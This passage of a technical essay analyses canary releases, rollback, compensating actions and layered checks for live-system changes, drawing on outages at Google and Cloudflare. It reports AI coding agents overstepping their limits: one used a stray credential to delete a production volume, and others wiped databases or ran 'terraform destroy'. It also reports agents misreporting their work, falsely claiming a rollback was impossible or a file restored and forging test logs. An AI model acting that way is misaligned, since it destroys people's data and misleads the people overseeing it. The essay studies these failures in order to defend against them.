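Gandalf uses the past 30 days to forecast how often each kind of fault should occur, and flags any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. It then treats each fault as a vote against every component updated on that machine shortly beforehand. A fault that came before an update counts in that update's favor, because the update can't have caused it. Votes count more when the fault comes soon after the update. A classifier trained on past releases then decides whether enough machines and customers are affected to justify a halt.

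One part of Gandalf analyzes the hour before and the hour after an update and produces a decision in about five minutes. Another analyzes 30 days and takes about three hours. Microsoft needed both because some faults developed slowly, including one that took more than 32 hours to detect.

During eight months of 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software on and around customers' virtual machines, and 92.4% of its alarms were correct. It stopped 99.2% of the suspicious releases in test, canary or pilot stages, before general production. Li and colleagues also report 100% recall, meaning that no bad release caused a serious outage, but Gandalf could still have missed other faults.

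Gandalf checked over 1,200 regional releases of the services that manage Azure. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. One miss came from incomplete logs and the other from a component that reported every problem as a generic timeout. The paper gives recall as 99.8%, which seems to be the share of releases without a missed fault. By the usual definition, recall was about 95%, because Gandalf caught 37 of 39 faults.

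Gandalf sometimes attributed failures to the wrong release. In one case, a faulty update deleted a folder, but nothing failed until a later update tried to use the folder, so Gandalf flagged the later update. In another case, a team wrongly insisted that its release had not caused some failures, and the release manager asked to bypass Gandalf's halt. Gandalf halted the release again at the next stage, and the team then found the fault in its own code.

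Microsoft reported these figures about its own system before AI agents made such changes. Meta's release checks, described earlier, are a newer equivalent with published false-alarm rates. Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* reports that Waze, which makes a navigation app, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

### Snapstone

When Cloudflare had its outages in late 2025, it already released software gradually, but configuration changes could still reach its whole network at once. Snapstone, which Cloudflare announced in May 2026, packages a configuration change, releases it in stages, monitors the results and rolls it back automatically if they worsen. Snapstone borrows this method from Cloudflare's software releases. Cloudflare's *Scaling with safety* describes how a program queries the company's store of health measurements during those releases as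 new code spreads.

A team can put almost anything in a package, from a data file to a single on-off switch. Before Snapstone, teams could release configuration gradually, but each had to do much of the work itself, and they did it inconsistently. Snapstone makes gradual release the default, which may matter more than any detail of the design.

Cloudflare also runs separate copies of Workers, its service for running customers' programs, for different groups of customers. Free customers get each change first, and the most critical groups get it more slowly. This release process ran more than 50 times in one week. The order protects paying customers, but a canary made up of free customers can't reveal a fault in a feature that only paying customers use.

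According to Cloudflare, the change behind its November outage would now fail at an early stage, after affecting a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible, because the oversized file crashed the program, and a crash shows up almost immediately even in a small canary. Cloudflare hasn't published how many bad changes Snapstone has stopped or how many good ones it has blocked. It also says that configuration no longer spreads instantly "in most cases", so some changes may still do so.

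### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Google Cloud had a worldwide outage on 12 June 2025 even though the faulty code had passed a gradual release. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reprints Google's report. The code was part of Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's cloud has permission and enough quota. The failure developed in three steps:

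1. On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check and released the code region by region. Nothing failed, because no policy yet used the new check.
2. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change put blank fields into the database, which copied them around the world within seconds.
3. Service Control read the blank fields, had no code to handle them and crashed. Each time it restarted, it read them again and crashed again, in every region.

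ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* lists OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare among the companies affected.

A larger or longer canary for the code would not have helped, because ordinary requests never ran the line that failed. The statistics above therefore don't apply. A canary for the policy would very probably have worked, because the blank fields would have crashed Service Control in one region and left the others running. Google has promised to spread such data in stages, with time to detect problems. A gate that rejected blank fields would have taken even less work.

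Google also thinks a feature flag, a switch that turns on new code for a few projects at a time, would have exposed the fault in staging. That seems optimistic unless staging also had a policy with blank fields.

The shop could have the same accident. Suppose an agent releases code on Monday for "buy two, get one free", and the canary looks fine because no item has that offer yet. On Thursday the agent adds the offer to 300 items and the checkout crashes. The harness needs a canary for Thursday's change as well, even though only data are changing.

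Google had another similar fault on 27 February 2026. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a configuration change to a safety filter that all the Gemini models depend on opened a code path that failed on certain requests. An automatic alert fired after 17 minutes. Engineers rolled the change back and added capacity, and full service returned 1 hour and 58 minutes after the trouble began. Google doesn't mention a canary in its report, but it promises mandatory validation checkpoints for future releases.

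### What a rollback needs

Before the June outage, Google's engineers had built a "red button" that turned off the new check. They identified the cause within ten minutes, had the button ready to apply after about 25 and finished applying it within 40. Most regions then began to recover, but the large Iowa region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because copies of Service Control there restarted together and overloaded the database they all had to read.

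The usual protection is randomized exponential backoff. Each program waits a random time of up to one second after its first failed attempt, then up to two, four and eight seconds after further failures, so that the attempts spread out. Service Control didn't have it. The shop's rollback should also spread out its restarts, a few servers at a time.

A rollback also needs a saved state to return to. The harness has to save the old prices before the commit, in a place where the agent can't delete them. Restoring the whole price table can do fresh damage, though. If an employee corrected the price of a fridge at 2:10, a full restore at 2:16 would bring back the error. It is safer to restore only the values that the agent wrote, and only where nobody has changed them since:

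```
UPDATE prices
SET price = saved.old_price
FROM saved
WHERE prices.item = saved.item
  AND saved.change_id = 'tonight'
  AND prices.price = saved.new_price
```

The last line is a commit guard on the rollback. If the guard skips an item, the script should report that to a person, since the item's price now reflects two changes.

The tools for detecting and reversing a change have to keep working when the changed system fails. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) describes Google's June outage from the perspective of a customer that hosts software projects. GitLab kept its measurements in Google's storage, so they became patchy during the outage. Its engineers couldn't open a support case because Google's console was down, and they struggled to remember the escalation procedure because their handbook was also offline. Google posted its first notice about an hour late because the outage had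 taken down its status page too.

Cloudflare dealt with the same weakness in its reliability program. It secures its internal tools with its own products, so an outage could lock out the people trying to fix it. Cloudflare built backup access for 18 key services and practiced using it with more than 200 staff in April 2026. At the shop, the script that checks and reverses changes shouldn't run on the servers the agent resizes.

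Practicing recovery matters because an untested recovery can make things worse. Walcer and colleagues recall that during a YouTube outage in 2016, engineers tried a risky way of shedding load and caused a cascade of further failures.

### Compensating actions

A rollback restores the shop's own data but can't undo what has already happened outside the shop. Suppose the agent prices the kettle at $0.29, the pre-commit checks miss it, and 30 customers buy one before the rollback ten minutes later. The rollback corrects the price, but the shop still has 30 orders and 30 card payments.

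It can offset these with compensating actions, which are new actions that make up for earlier ones. A long-established method called a saga plans them in advance. The programmer divides a task into steps and writes a compensating action for each. If the fourth step fails, the program compensates for the third, then the second, then the first. Sah and colleagues sort effects into three classes, which look like this at the shop:

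| Effect | Class | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| New price in the database | Reversible | Write the old price back |
| Charge to a customer's card | Compensatable | Cancel the order and refund it |
| Email announcing the price | Irreversible | Send a correction |

A refund doesn't restore the earlier state. The customer sees a charge and a refund, may wait days for the money and still has no kettle. Honoring the orders might be better. Each kettle costs the shop $27, so selling 30 of them at $0.29 would lose about $800, which the shop may prefer to annoying its customers. An automatic rule can't easily make that decision, but it can hold the 30 orders until 9 a.m.

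Compensating actions also change a live system and carry the usual risks. If a refund's confirmation is lost, a simple retry pays the customer twice, so each refund needs an idempotency key such as the order number. A cap on the night's total refunds limits the damage if the assertion was wrong and the orders were fine. Refunds can also fail outright, so the harness should keep a list of unfinished ones for someone to handle in the morning.

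### STRATUS

An agent can also use rollback to experiment. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system of agents that repair cloud faults without a person and undo any repair that makes matters worse. The system measures how bad things are with a weighted sum:

```
severity = w1 * alerts + w2 * broken service guarantees + w3 * unhealthy machines
```

A total crash counts as infinite. Each repair then goes through these steps:

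1. STRATUS records the current state and its severity.
2. The repair agent runs a plan of up to 20 commands.
3. If severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the result. Otherwise it undoes the commands, starting with the latest, and the agent can try another plan.

Every plan ends with severity no higher than when it began, so by induction severity at the end of any plan can't exceed its level when the agents started work. The proof assumes that undoing restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent writes at a time. To make the first assumption more realistic, STRATUS rejects commands it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

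Chen and colleagues tested the system on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that injects faults into an emulated cloud. They used GPT-4o, a model that is now old, and also switched off parts of STRATUS to see what mattered:

| Version | Problems solved, of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS with undo and retry | 9 | 812 seconds |
| Retry without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |
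| Best competing agent | 6 | 223 seconds |

Retrying without undoing solved only one more problem than a single attempt, apparently because each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next. Thirteen problems is a small test, but the six-problem gap between retrying with and without undo is unlikely to be due to chance. However, STRATUS took nearly four times as long as its best competitor.

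On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50%), while the benchmark's own agent had a success rate of about 9%. In eight problems, the injected fault disappeared when the affected program restarted, and STRATUS exploited this by restarting the failing programs one by one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not work on lasting faults, such as a wrong configuration.

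The guarantee doesn't cover what happens during a plan. In one of the paper's examples, a bad repair raises severity from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. The other agents never see the severity of 30, but customers using the service at that moment would get errors.

There is little evidence so far from real use of assertions and rollback on live changes. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of published research, finds that support for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. Newer benchmarks include *SREGym* (2026), which tests repair agents on live failures.

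The severity score also limits what STRATUS can detect. A kettle priced at $0.29 sets off no alert, breaks no service guarantee and leaves every machine healthy, so its severity is zero. To apply the same rule to its prices, the shop would have to add a measure such as profit per order to the score.

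## What agent incidents show about the three checks

Conventional software caused the outages described so far, at Cloudflare, Google and Amazon, but AI agents have damaged live systems too. In several cases the customer or the vendor has published a detailed account. Somebody was usually using the agent at the time, so these weren't fully unattended pipelines, but nobody reviewed the harmful change before it took effect.

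### PocketOS

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, sells software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. In late April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence of events:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
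2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. The volume held the live database and its backups, and all of it was gone in nine seconds.

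Reports disagree on the date of the deletion. In a post that the news site Tom's Hardware dates to 25 April, Crane wrote that the deletion happened the previous afternoon. An article in the AI Incident Database gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday, so Friday the 24th is more likely.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

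Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and confirms the request and the token. Crane complains that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered all the data from its off-site disaster backups. The restore took about an hour, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), although Crane had already waited more than 30 hours for an answer when he wrote his post.

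Whether a count cap fires on a single deletion depends on what it counts. Suppose the cap allows one object or 1% of the total, whichever is larger, like the earlier rule for a shop with few servers:

```
volumes deleted:           1       limit: 1      passes
live records deleted:      100%    limit: 1%     fires
```

Railway's software handles volumes and doesn't count the customer records inside them, so a cap there would need a substitute measure, such as the number of bytes or attached backups. A simpler rule would block the deletion of any volume that a running service uses, unless the request includes a reason. The rule would have to run at Railway, because the agent sent its request straight there from a command line. A cap inside PocketOS's own price or booking software would not have applied.

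A count cap works much better against the opposite kind of accident. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted the files. At that rate, a cap of 100 files would have stopped the deletion after about a fifth of a second.

PocketOS's agent was working in staging, and Railway offers a feature called staged changes, which holds edits until somebody reviews them. The agent's request bypassed both because the agent could read a file containing a token for the live system. Crane knew the token existed but didn't know what it could do.

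The main problem was that Crane had nothing recent to restore, not that detection was slow. An assertion would have detected within seconds that the database had stopped responding, but Crane contacted Railway publicly within ten minutes even without one.

Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API erased them immediately. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume another customer lost on 13 April, a Railway employee explains that the API "bypasses this safeguard". Railway therefore probably knew about the gap before the PocketOS deletion. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API, as Tom's Hardware reports.

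Unlike Google's pending quota cut, this delay gives people a warning. A soft-deleted database normally becomes unavailable immediately, but its data stays on disk, so customers complain while somebody can still undo the deletion.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because models' after-the-fact explanations were unreliable in the experiments described earlier. There is much stronger evidence that written instructions against destructive commands didn't prevent one.

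### Replit

Replit sells a platform where an AI agent builds and runs software for people who may not know how to program. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had been using it for nine days to build an app. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts that Lemkin wanted a front end for a database of business contacts and told the agent to freeze the code. When he later returned, the agent had erased the database. According to SFist (2025), he had also told it to show him all proposed changes before making them.

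Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and wrote that this should never be possible.

Lemkin had asked for a freeze on changes, but nothing enforced this staging gate, and the agent could still write to the live database. Masad's first remedy, quoted by LatestLY, was to separate the development and production databases automatically. Fortune (2025) also reports a planning-only mode in which the agent can't change the live code, and Tom's Hardware reports a promise to enforce code freezes. A separate database branch would have prevented this incident, because the agent would have erased only a test copy. As with PocketOS, this assumes the agent had no stray credential.

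A count cap would also have fired, because the agent deleted the whole database, but only if the cap covered the command the agent used. In PostgreSQL, for example, an ordinary delete trigger that counts rows doesn't detect TRUNCATE, which empties a table in one step. Comparing the number of rows before and after the command, inside the same transaction, works for both DELETE and TRUNCATE.

The rollback shows why an operator shouldn't rely on an agent's account of the damage. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway, and it worked. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit had backups all along. An assertion that counted the contacts and automatically started the rollback would have limited the loss to a short interruption.

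Agents still confuse live and test systems. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a similar mix-up by Claude Opus 5 in which backups saved only part of the data.

### A Terraform cleanup that removed a course platform

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he explains how Claude Code destroyed the platform that held two and a half years of students' homework.

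Grigorev was moving another website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, the infrastructure tool described earlier. Terraform keeps a state file, a list of everything it manages. He put the new site in the same setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had recommended keeping them apart. On the night of 26 February 2026, things went wrong in this order:

1. Grigorev had a new computer and had left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the existing servers as if they didn't exist and planned to create everything again. He noticed the long list and cancelled, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
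2. He asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.
3. He copied the old Terraform folder across so the agent could compare. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform.
4. The agent reported that it couldn't finish the cleanup piece by piece and switched to `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file.

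The deletion removed the database, network, servers and automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) also traces the accident to the setup on the new laptop. The details are Grigorev's own account, but he blames himself more than the agent or Amazon, so he has little to gain from exaggerating.

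A count cap on the plan would have triggered twice. The first plan created many resources where the baseline was empty. A carefully designed cap holds such a plan, as it holds a new item with no old price, because there is no earlier value to compare it with. The last plan deleted 100% of the resources Terraform managed.

The weak point is what happens after the cap fires. "Removing tonight's duplicates" would have been a convincing reason. Grigorev believed it himself, since he read the agent's message about `terraform destroy` and let it continue. Code could have tested the claim:

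```
planned = ids_in_destroy_plan()
duplicates = ids_created_since("22:00")
planned.issubset(duplicates)      # False: the course database is older
```

Terraform separates planning from applying, which provides a natural staging gate, but the agent ran both commands, one of them with automatic approval. The gate would have stopped the deletion if a separate program had held the credentials to apply a plan.

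An assertion would have detected the loss immediately, but Grigorev would have had no backup to restore. He has since added an assertion that tests the backups. Every night a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query on it. He also keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, has turned on deletion protection in two places and now runs every Terraform command himself. That last change ends the agent's autonomy over infrastructure, and it wouldn't be practical for an operator with hundreds of changes a night.

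### A deleted television season

The production company Mastiff reportedly let an AI agent onto its server and lost the finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality competition that was due to start on 22 November 2026. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) relays this from a report in the newspaper *Aftonbladet*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* gives much the same story.

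TV4, which was to broadcast the series, disputes part of this account. Its program director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed human error and a backup that didn't work, and denied that an AI agent had acted independently. An agent could still have run the destructive command on somebody's instructions. The raw footage survives, but Mastiff has to edit the season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere to next year.

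Landymore doesn't report what the agent was asked to do, so we can only guess whether a cap or a branch would have helped. A count cap would probably have fired if thousands of files were deleted separately, but it might have missed the deletion of one folder. TV4 confirms that the backup failed, and a nightly restore test like Grigorev's could have revealed that weeks earlier, regardless of who or what deleted the files.

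### Wrong values and bad configurations

Rate-of-change caps work better against wrong values than against deletions, but deletions are much more common in the published cases. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) includes 134 reports of destructive operations, 10 of corrupted data and 2 of excessive cloud resources.

The incident that best fits a cap is a transfer between a user's cryptocurrency wallets. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) describes a complaint, supported only by the user's word, about a request to Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency position. The agent moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital token that tracks the dollar, from the user's ordinary wallet to a futures trading wallet, which was nearly the whole available balance. A rule that holds any transfer above 25% of the balance would have stopped it, and code could also have compared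 the amount with what closing the position required. The money still belonged to the user, so an assertion on the two balances could have triggered a transfer back.

In another user's report, there was no earlier value to compare the wrong one with. Al Hasan and Biswas recount that a developer asked Claude Code to set up a database on Microsoft's Azure cloud for a 35-megabyte dataset. The agent chose one that cost $375 a month and duplicated some other services. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

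A rate-of-change cap misses this because a new database has no earlier cost to compare against, just as a new kettle has no earlier price. The operator needs an invariant on state, such as "no development database costs more than $50 a month", which a gate could test before the agent creates anything. An assertion would have worked nearly as well. The bill averaged about $13 a day, so a script that compared the first day's charges with the expected ones would have cut the loss by over 99%.

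A third report describes two faults in a program running on Cloudflare's Workers service. The developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code without modifying any existing code. It edited the configuration file anyway, and the bad configuration kept the system from starting. It also added a library without checking that the library worked on Workers, which crashed the live program and forced an emergency rollback.

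The developer's instruction was really a count cap with a limit of zero, and version-control software can test it:

```
removed = sum(lines_removed(f) for f in changed_files)
removed == 0
```

An edited line counts as one line removed and one added, so the test would have caught the configuration change. It would have missed the new library, because adding it removed no lines. Starting the program on a test copy of Workers would probably have exposed both faults. According to the developer, the agent also claimed to have restored the configuration file when it hadn't, so an assertion would have had to read the file itself.

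### How the checks would have done

In this table, "stops" assumes that somebody had set up the check on the route the agent actually took.

| Incident | Rate-of-change cap | Branch and gate | Post-commit assertion | Whose word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | misses if it counts volumes, stops if it counts records | missed, because a stray token bypassed staging | detects, but needs a surviving backup | customer and vendor |
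| Replit | stops if it covers every way of deleting | stops | limits, since the rollback worked | customer and vendor |
| Course platform | stops unless somebody accepts the reason | stops if the agent can't apply its own plan | detects, but needs a surviving backup | Grigorev |
| Television season | unknown | unknown | limits if it tests the backup beforehand | unnamed sources, disputed by TV4 |
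| USDT transfer | stops | stops if the transfer waits in an outbox | limits | one user |
| Azure database | misses, as there is no baseline | stops with a price limit | limits to about a day's cost | one user |
| Workers program | stops the edit, misses the library | stops | limits | one user |

### 547 reports from GitHub

To build their collection, Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 issues from the public issue trackers of 13 AI coding projects, including Claude Code. A vote by three language models narrowed these to 789 possible safety failures, and three people then read those and confirmed 547. On two trial sets of 30 and 39 issues, the two trained annotators agreed almost perfectly with the lead author (Cohen's kappa was 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 is complete agreement).

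They sorted the failures into 33 types. These are the six with the most bearing on the checks:

| Type of failure | Reports | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an instruction or constraint | 221 | 40.4% |
| Deleted or overwrote something irreversibly | 134 | 24.5% |
| Got around an access control | 100 | 18.3% |
| Claimed to have done something without evidence | 86 | 15.7% |
| Forged evidence, such as a test log | 53 | 9.7% |
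| Presented unsafe work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |

One report can count under several types. The 100 reports of bypassed controls suggest that PocketOS's stray token wasn't an isolated case. The last three rows are a strong reason to base assertions on the live system, since an agent may say a job is finished when it isn't.

Some of this damage never reached a live system. In one report, an agent working on a developer's project deleted 3,421 lines of working code over eight hours and added 555 that didn't work. A cap on deleted lines could have interrupted that session. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 reports as high or critical in severity, on a scale that covers lost development work as well as outages.

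Bug fixing and configuration account for over 65% of the reports. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk of catastrophic failure rises directly with an agent's freedom to change its environment. That is plausible, but their data can't establish it because, as they acknowledge, a collection of failures doesn't show how often tasks fail. If developers mostly use agents to fix bugs, most failures will happen during bug fixing even if it is no riskier than other work.

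It is also hard to tell what failed. In a sample of 15 reports, Al Hasan and Biswas attributed nine failures to the model and six to the software around it.

### Cyera's 188 cases

Halamish and Tokarev's study comes from the research team at Cyera, which sells data security software. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, research, news reports and online discussions. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select the relevant ones and group them, and their team reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, an AI system harmed an organization's live systems without any attacker.

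The study doesn't include the prompts or say how often the reviewers overruled the model, so an outsider can't repeat the selection. The categories don't add up to either total:

```
weak access control, bypassed safeguards:     59
exposed data and secrets:                     22
real-world damage:                           137
    deletion                 65
    service disruption       30
    silent errors in data    23
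    financial harm           19
total:                                       218
```

Some cases may also be duplicates. Halamish and Tokarev list three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of exactly $47,000. That could be a coincidence, or one story that changed as people retold it. A spending cap would have limited the damage in any of them.

Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series that accompanied the launch of Agent Guardian, its product for controlling agents, so the company has a commercial reason to find a large problem. That doesn't make the cases false, and several match first-hand accounts, but the total of 188 is best treated as one company's count under its own rules.

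Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. If use grew faster than the number of cases, though, each agent may have become safer.

### Safe runs, lost stories and hindsight

Neither collection counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. If agents made a million changes to live systems in the period Cyera studied, 188 harmful ones would be about one in 5,300, or about one in 5.3 million if they made a billion. An operator choosing a cap needs to know which is closer, because the share of harmful changes determines how many harmless changes are worth blocking.

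People are also more likely to report dramatic losses, such as a deleted database, than small ones, such as a kettle priced 8% too low, even if the small ones happen far more often. Wrong-value cases may therefore seem rare because people often don't notice or report them. Successful checks rarely become public either. Grigorev stopped Terraform's first faulty run when he saw a long list of resources being created, and the public knows this only because a disaster followed.

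Secondhand summaries of these incidents add errors. More than a week after Amazon had restored the homework, OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organization's incident monitor, still described it as lost. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the outage as 30 hours, which seems to be how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his post. It also files the car rental software under real estate. Cyera, which used OECD records among its sources, still described some PocketOS data as permanently lost a month after Railway had recovered it.

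Claims about prevention are the least reliable part of most accounts. Within days of the PocketOS deletion, the software company Lushbinary's blog post *AI Agent Production Guardrails* (2026) listed ten safeguards that "would have prevented it". Such a list is easy to write once everybody knows which token, request and volume were involved. PocketOS already had written rules, a staging environment and backups, all of which would have seemed sensible safeguards a week before the deletion.

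The verdicts in the table above have the same weakness. They also assume that the agent would have given up after a block, but when Grigorev's agent couldn't finish a cleanup, it chose a much broader command. A fairer test would be to write the caps, gates and assertions first, then apply them unchanged to later incidents and to a large sample of ordinary runs, counting how often they block harmless actions in the ordinary runs.

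## How the checks fail together

Caps, gates and assertions each miss many bad changes, so the usual advice is to run all three and rely on one to catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain this with the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up.

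In Dung and Mai's example, ten protections each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection. The example is about methods for making AI models safe, but the same arithmetic applies to the shop.

### Three checks and one shared fault

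Suppose that for 5% of bad changes, a single fault defeats all three of the shop's checks at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Of the remaining bad changes, the caps miss 30%, the gate misses 40% and the assertions miss 30%.

```
all independent:        0.30 * 0.40 * 0.30 = 3.6% missed
shared fault in 5%:     0.05 + 0.95 * 0.036 = 8.4% missed
```

The shared fault more than doubles the misses. About 16% of bad changes get past both the cap and the gate and go live. The assertion catches roughly half of those, but only after the harm has begun.

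Improving the existing checks doesn't reduce the 5%, as this table shows:

| What the shop does | Bad changes missed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.4% |
| Halves every check's miss rate | 5.4% |
| Halves the shared fault, to 2.5% | 6.0% |
| Adds a fourth check that misses 30% and has the same shared fault | 6.0% |
| Adds a fourth check that misses 30% and doesn't have it | 2.5% |

The shop's 5% is a guess. Nuclear engineers have better data, because US regulators have kept records of common-cause failures for decades. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) lists estimates for groups of three similar components, in which all three fail in 0.6% to 2.6% of failure events. These percentages measure something different from the shop's 5%, but even the lowest makes a triple failure much more likely than it would be if failures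 were independent. Suppose each of three pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion attempts. If triple failures make up 0.6% of failure events, that happens roughly once in 55,000 attempts.

Checks can also fail together without a single shared fault, because some changes are hard for every check. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and half the cases are hard. Each misses 30% on average, so independence predicts that both miss 9%. The real figure is the average of 1% and 25%, or 13%. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula, which comes from older work on software reliability:

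```
both miss = (average miss of A) * (average miss of B) + covariance
```

The covariance, here 4 percentage points, is positive when the cases that are hard for one check are also hard for the other.

### A feed, a credential and an author

One bad data feed can defeat all three of the shop's checks. Suppose the traffic counter sticks at zero. The agent proposes cutting the servers from 40 to 30, which is within the 25% cap. The gate passes the change because it relies on the same counter. Ten minutes after the commit, the assertion passes because 30 servers are healthy, as expected. The next night the agent cuts the servers to 23 in the same way, and at the evening peak of 3,000 requests a second, nearly a quarter of requests fail. False usage data caused Google's quota outages in much the same way.

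An agent with a credential that can write directly to the live system, like the token the agent found at PocketOS, can bypass the cap and the gate. If the harness starts the assertion after each commit, a direct write bypasses that too, but an assertion started by a timer every ten minutes would still run.

The third common fault is that the same agent writes both the change and its tests. If the agent reads a supplier's euro prices as dollars, it will set the wrong price and then write a test that compares that price with the same wrong cost.

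Giving the tests to a different agent helps less than it would if agents made unrelated mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), agents using models from several companies wrote the same program from a specification first used in a 1986 experiment with human programmers. Of a million inputs, 429 made at least two of the 48 versions fail, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many versions contained the same geometrical mistake, even when they were written in different programming languages.

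When three versions voted, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131. But one very bad version accounted for over half of all the failures, so outvoting it produced much of the gain.

### Rules and model judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks miss the same dangerous action. The test used 560 actions that a check should block. The checks were language models acting as judges and a set of 174 text-matching rules.

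| Pair of checks | Both miss, if independent | Both missed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model judge | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two model judges | 1.1% | 5.2% |

A check's accuracy alone was a poor guide to how much it added. Yang extended the rules with a pack for cloud services, which cut their miss rate by a fifth, but the pack caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed.

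The result may overstate how well the rules work, because 473 of the 560 actions came from collections that the developers had used to tune or patch the rules. On the other 87, the rules missed 53%. Yang also found too few joint misses to establish that the rules and judges fail independently. The test didn't include a cap on values, a branch gate or an assertion.

Judges could also answer "review", and one did so for 47 of the 560 actions. That judge missed 1.4% if "review" counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. In an unattended pipeline, the second figure applies unless the harness holds the action until someone reviews it.

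### Google Compute Engine, May 2025

A check can fail by never running, and this is easy to overlook. On 19 May 2025 a configuration change at Google Compute Engine, which rents out virtual machines, mistakenly turned off a switch that controlled how the service reported each machine's state. Google had safety checks to make such changes spread gradually, but they "failed to be triggered" and the change spread rapidly, according to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025).

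Spot machines, which Google rents out cheaply and can take back at short notice, got stuck while shutting down. The backlog slowed the creation of new machines in two large US regions. At the worst point, a typical request there took minutes instead of seconds. Machines already running kept working.

Monitoring, a later layer, did alert engineers after 45 minutes, but they didn't begin the rollback for another 6 hours and 21 minutes. The incident lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes. Google's report doesn't explain why the checks failed to trigger. The company paused similar changes to the system and promised a full audit of its safety checks.

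A log with no alarms looks the same whether the check found nothing or never ran. Suppose the shop's caps normally stop one price every ten nights. The chance of 30 nights in a row without an alarm is then 0.9^30, or about 4%, so an attentive engineer might suspect a fault after a month. If a cap normally fires once a year, a month without an alarm is almost no evidence of a fault.

Checks that use a language model can also change unnoticed. In 50 of 112 batches, one of Yang's judges ran on a different model version than the one requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was the version field Yang recorded with each call.

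### Sending changes that a check must refuse

The shop can find a dead check within a day by sending it bad changes on purpose. It adds a hidden item, a test kettle priced at $30 that no customer can see or buy. Each night, before the agent starts, a script submits new prices for the test kettle by the same route the agent uses:

```
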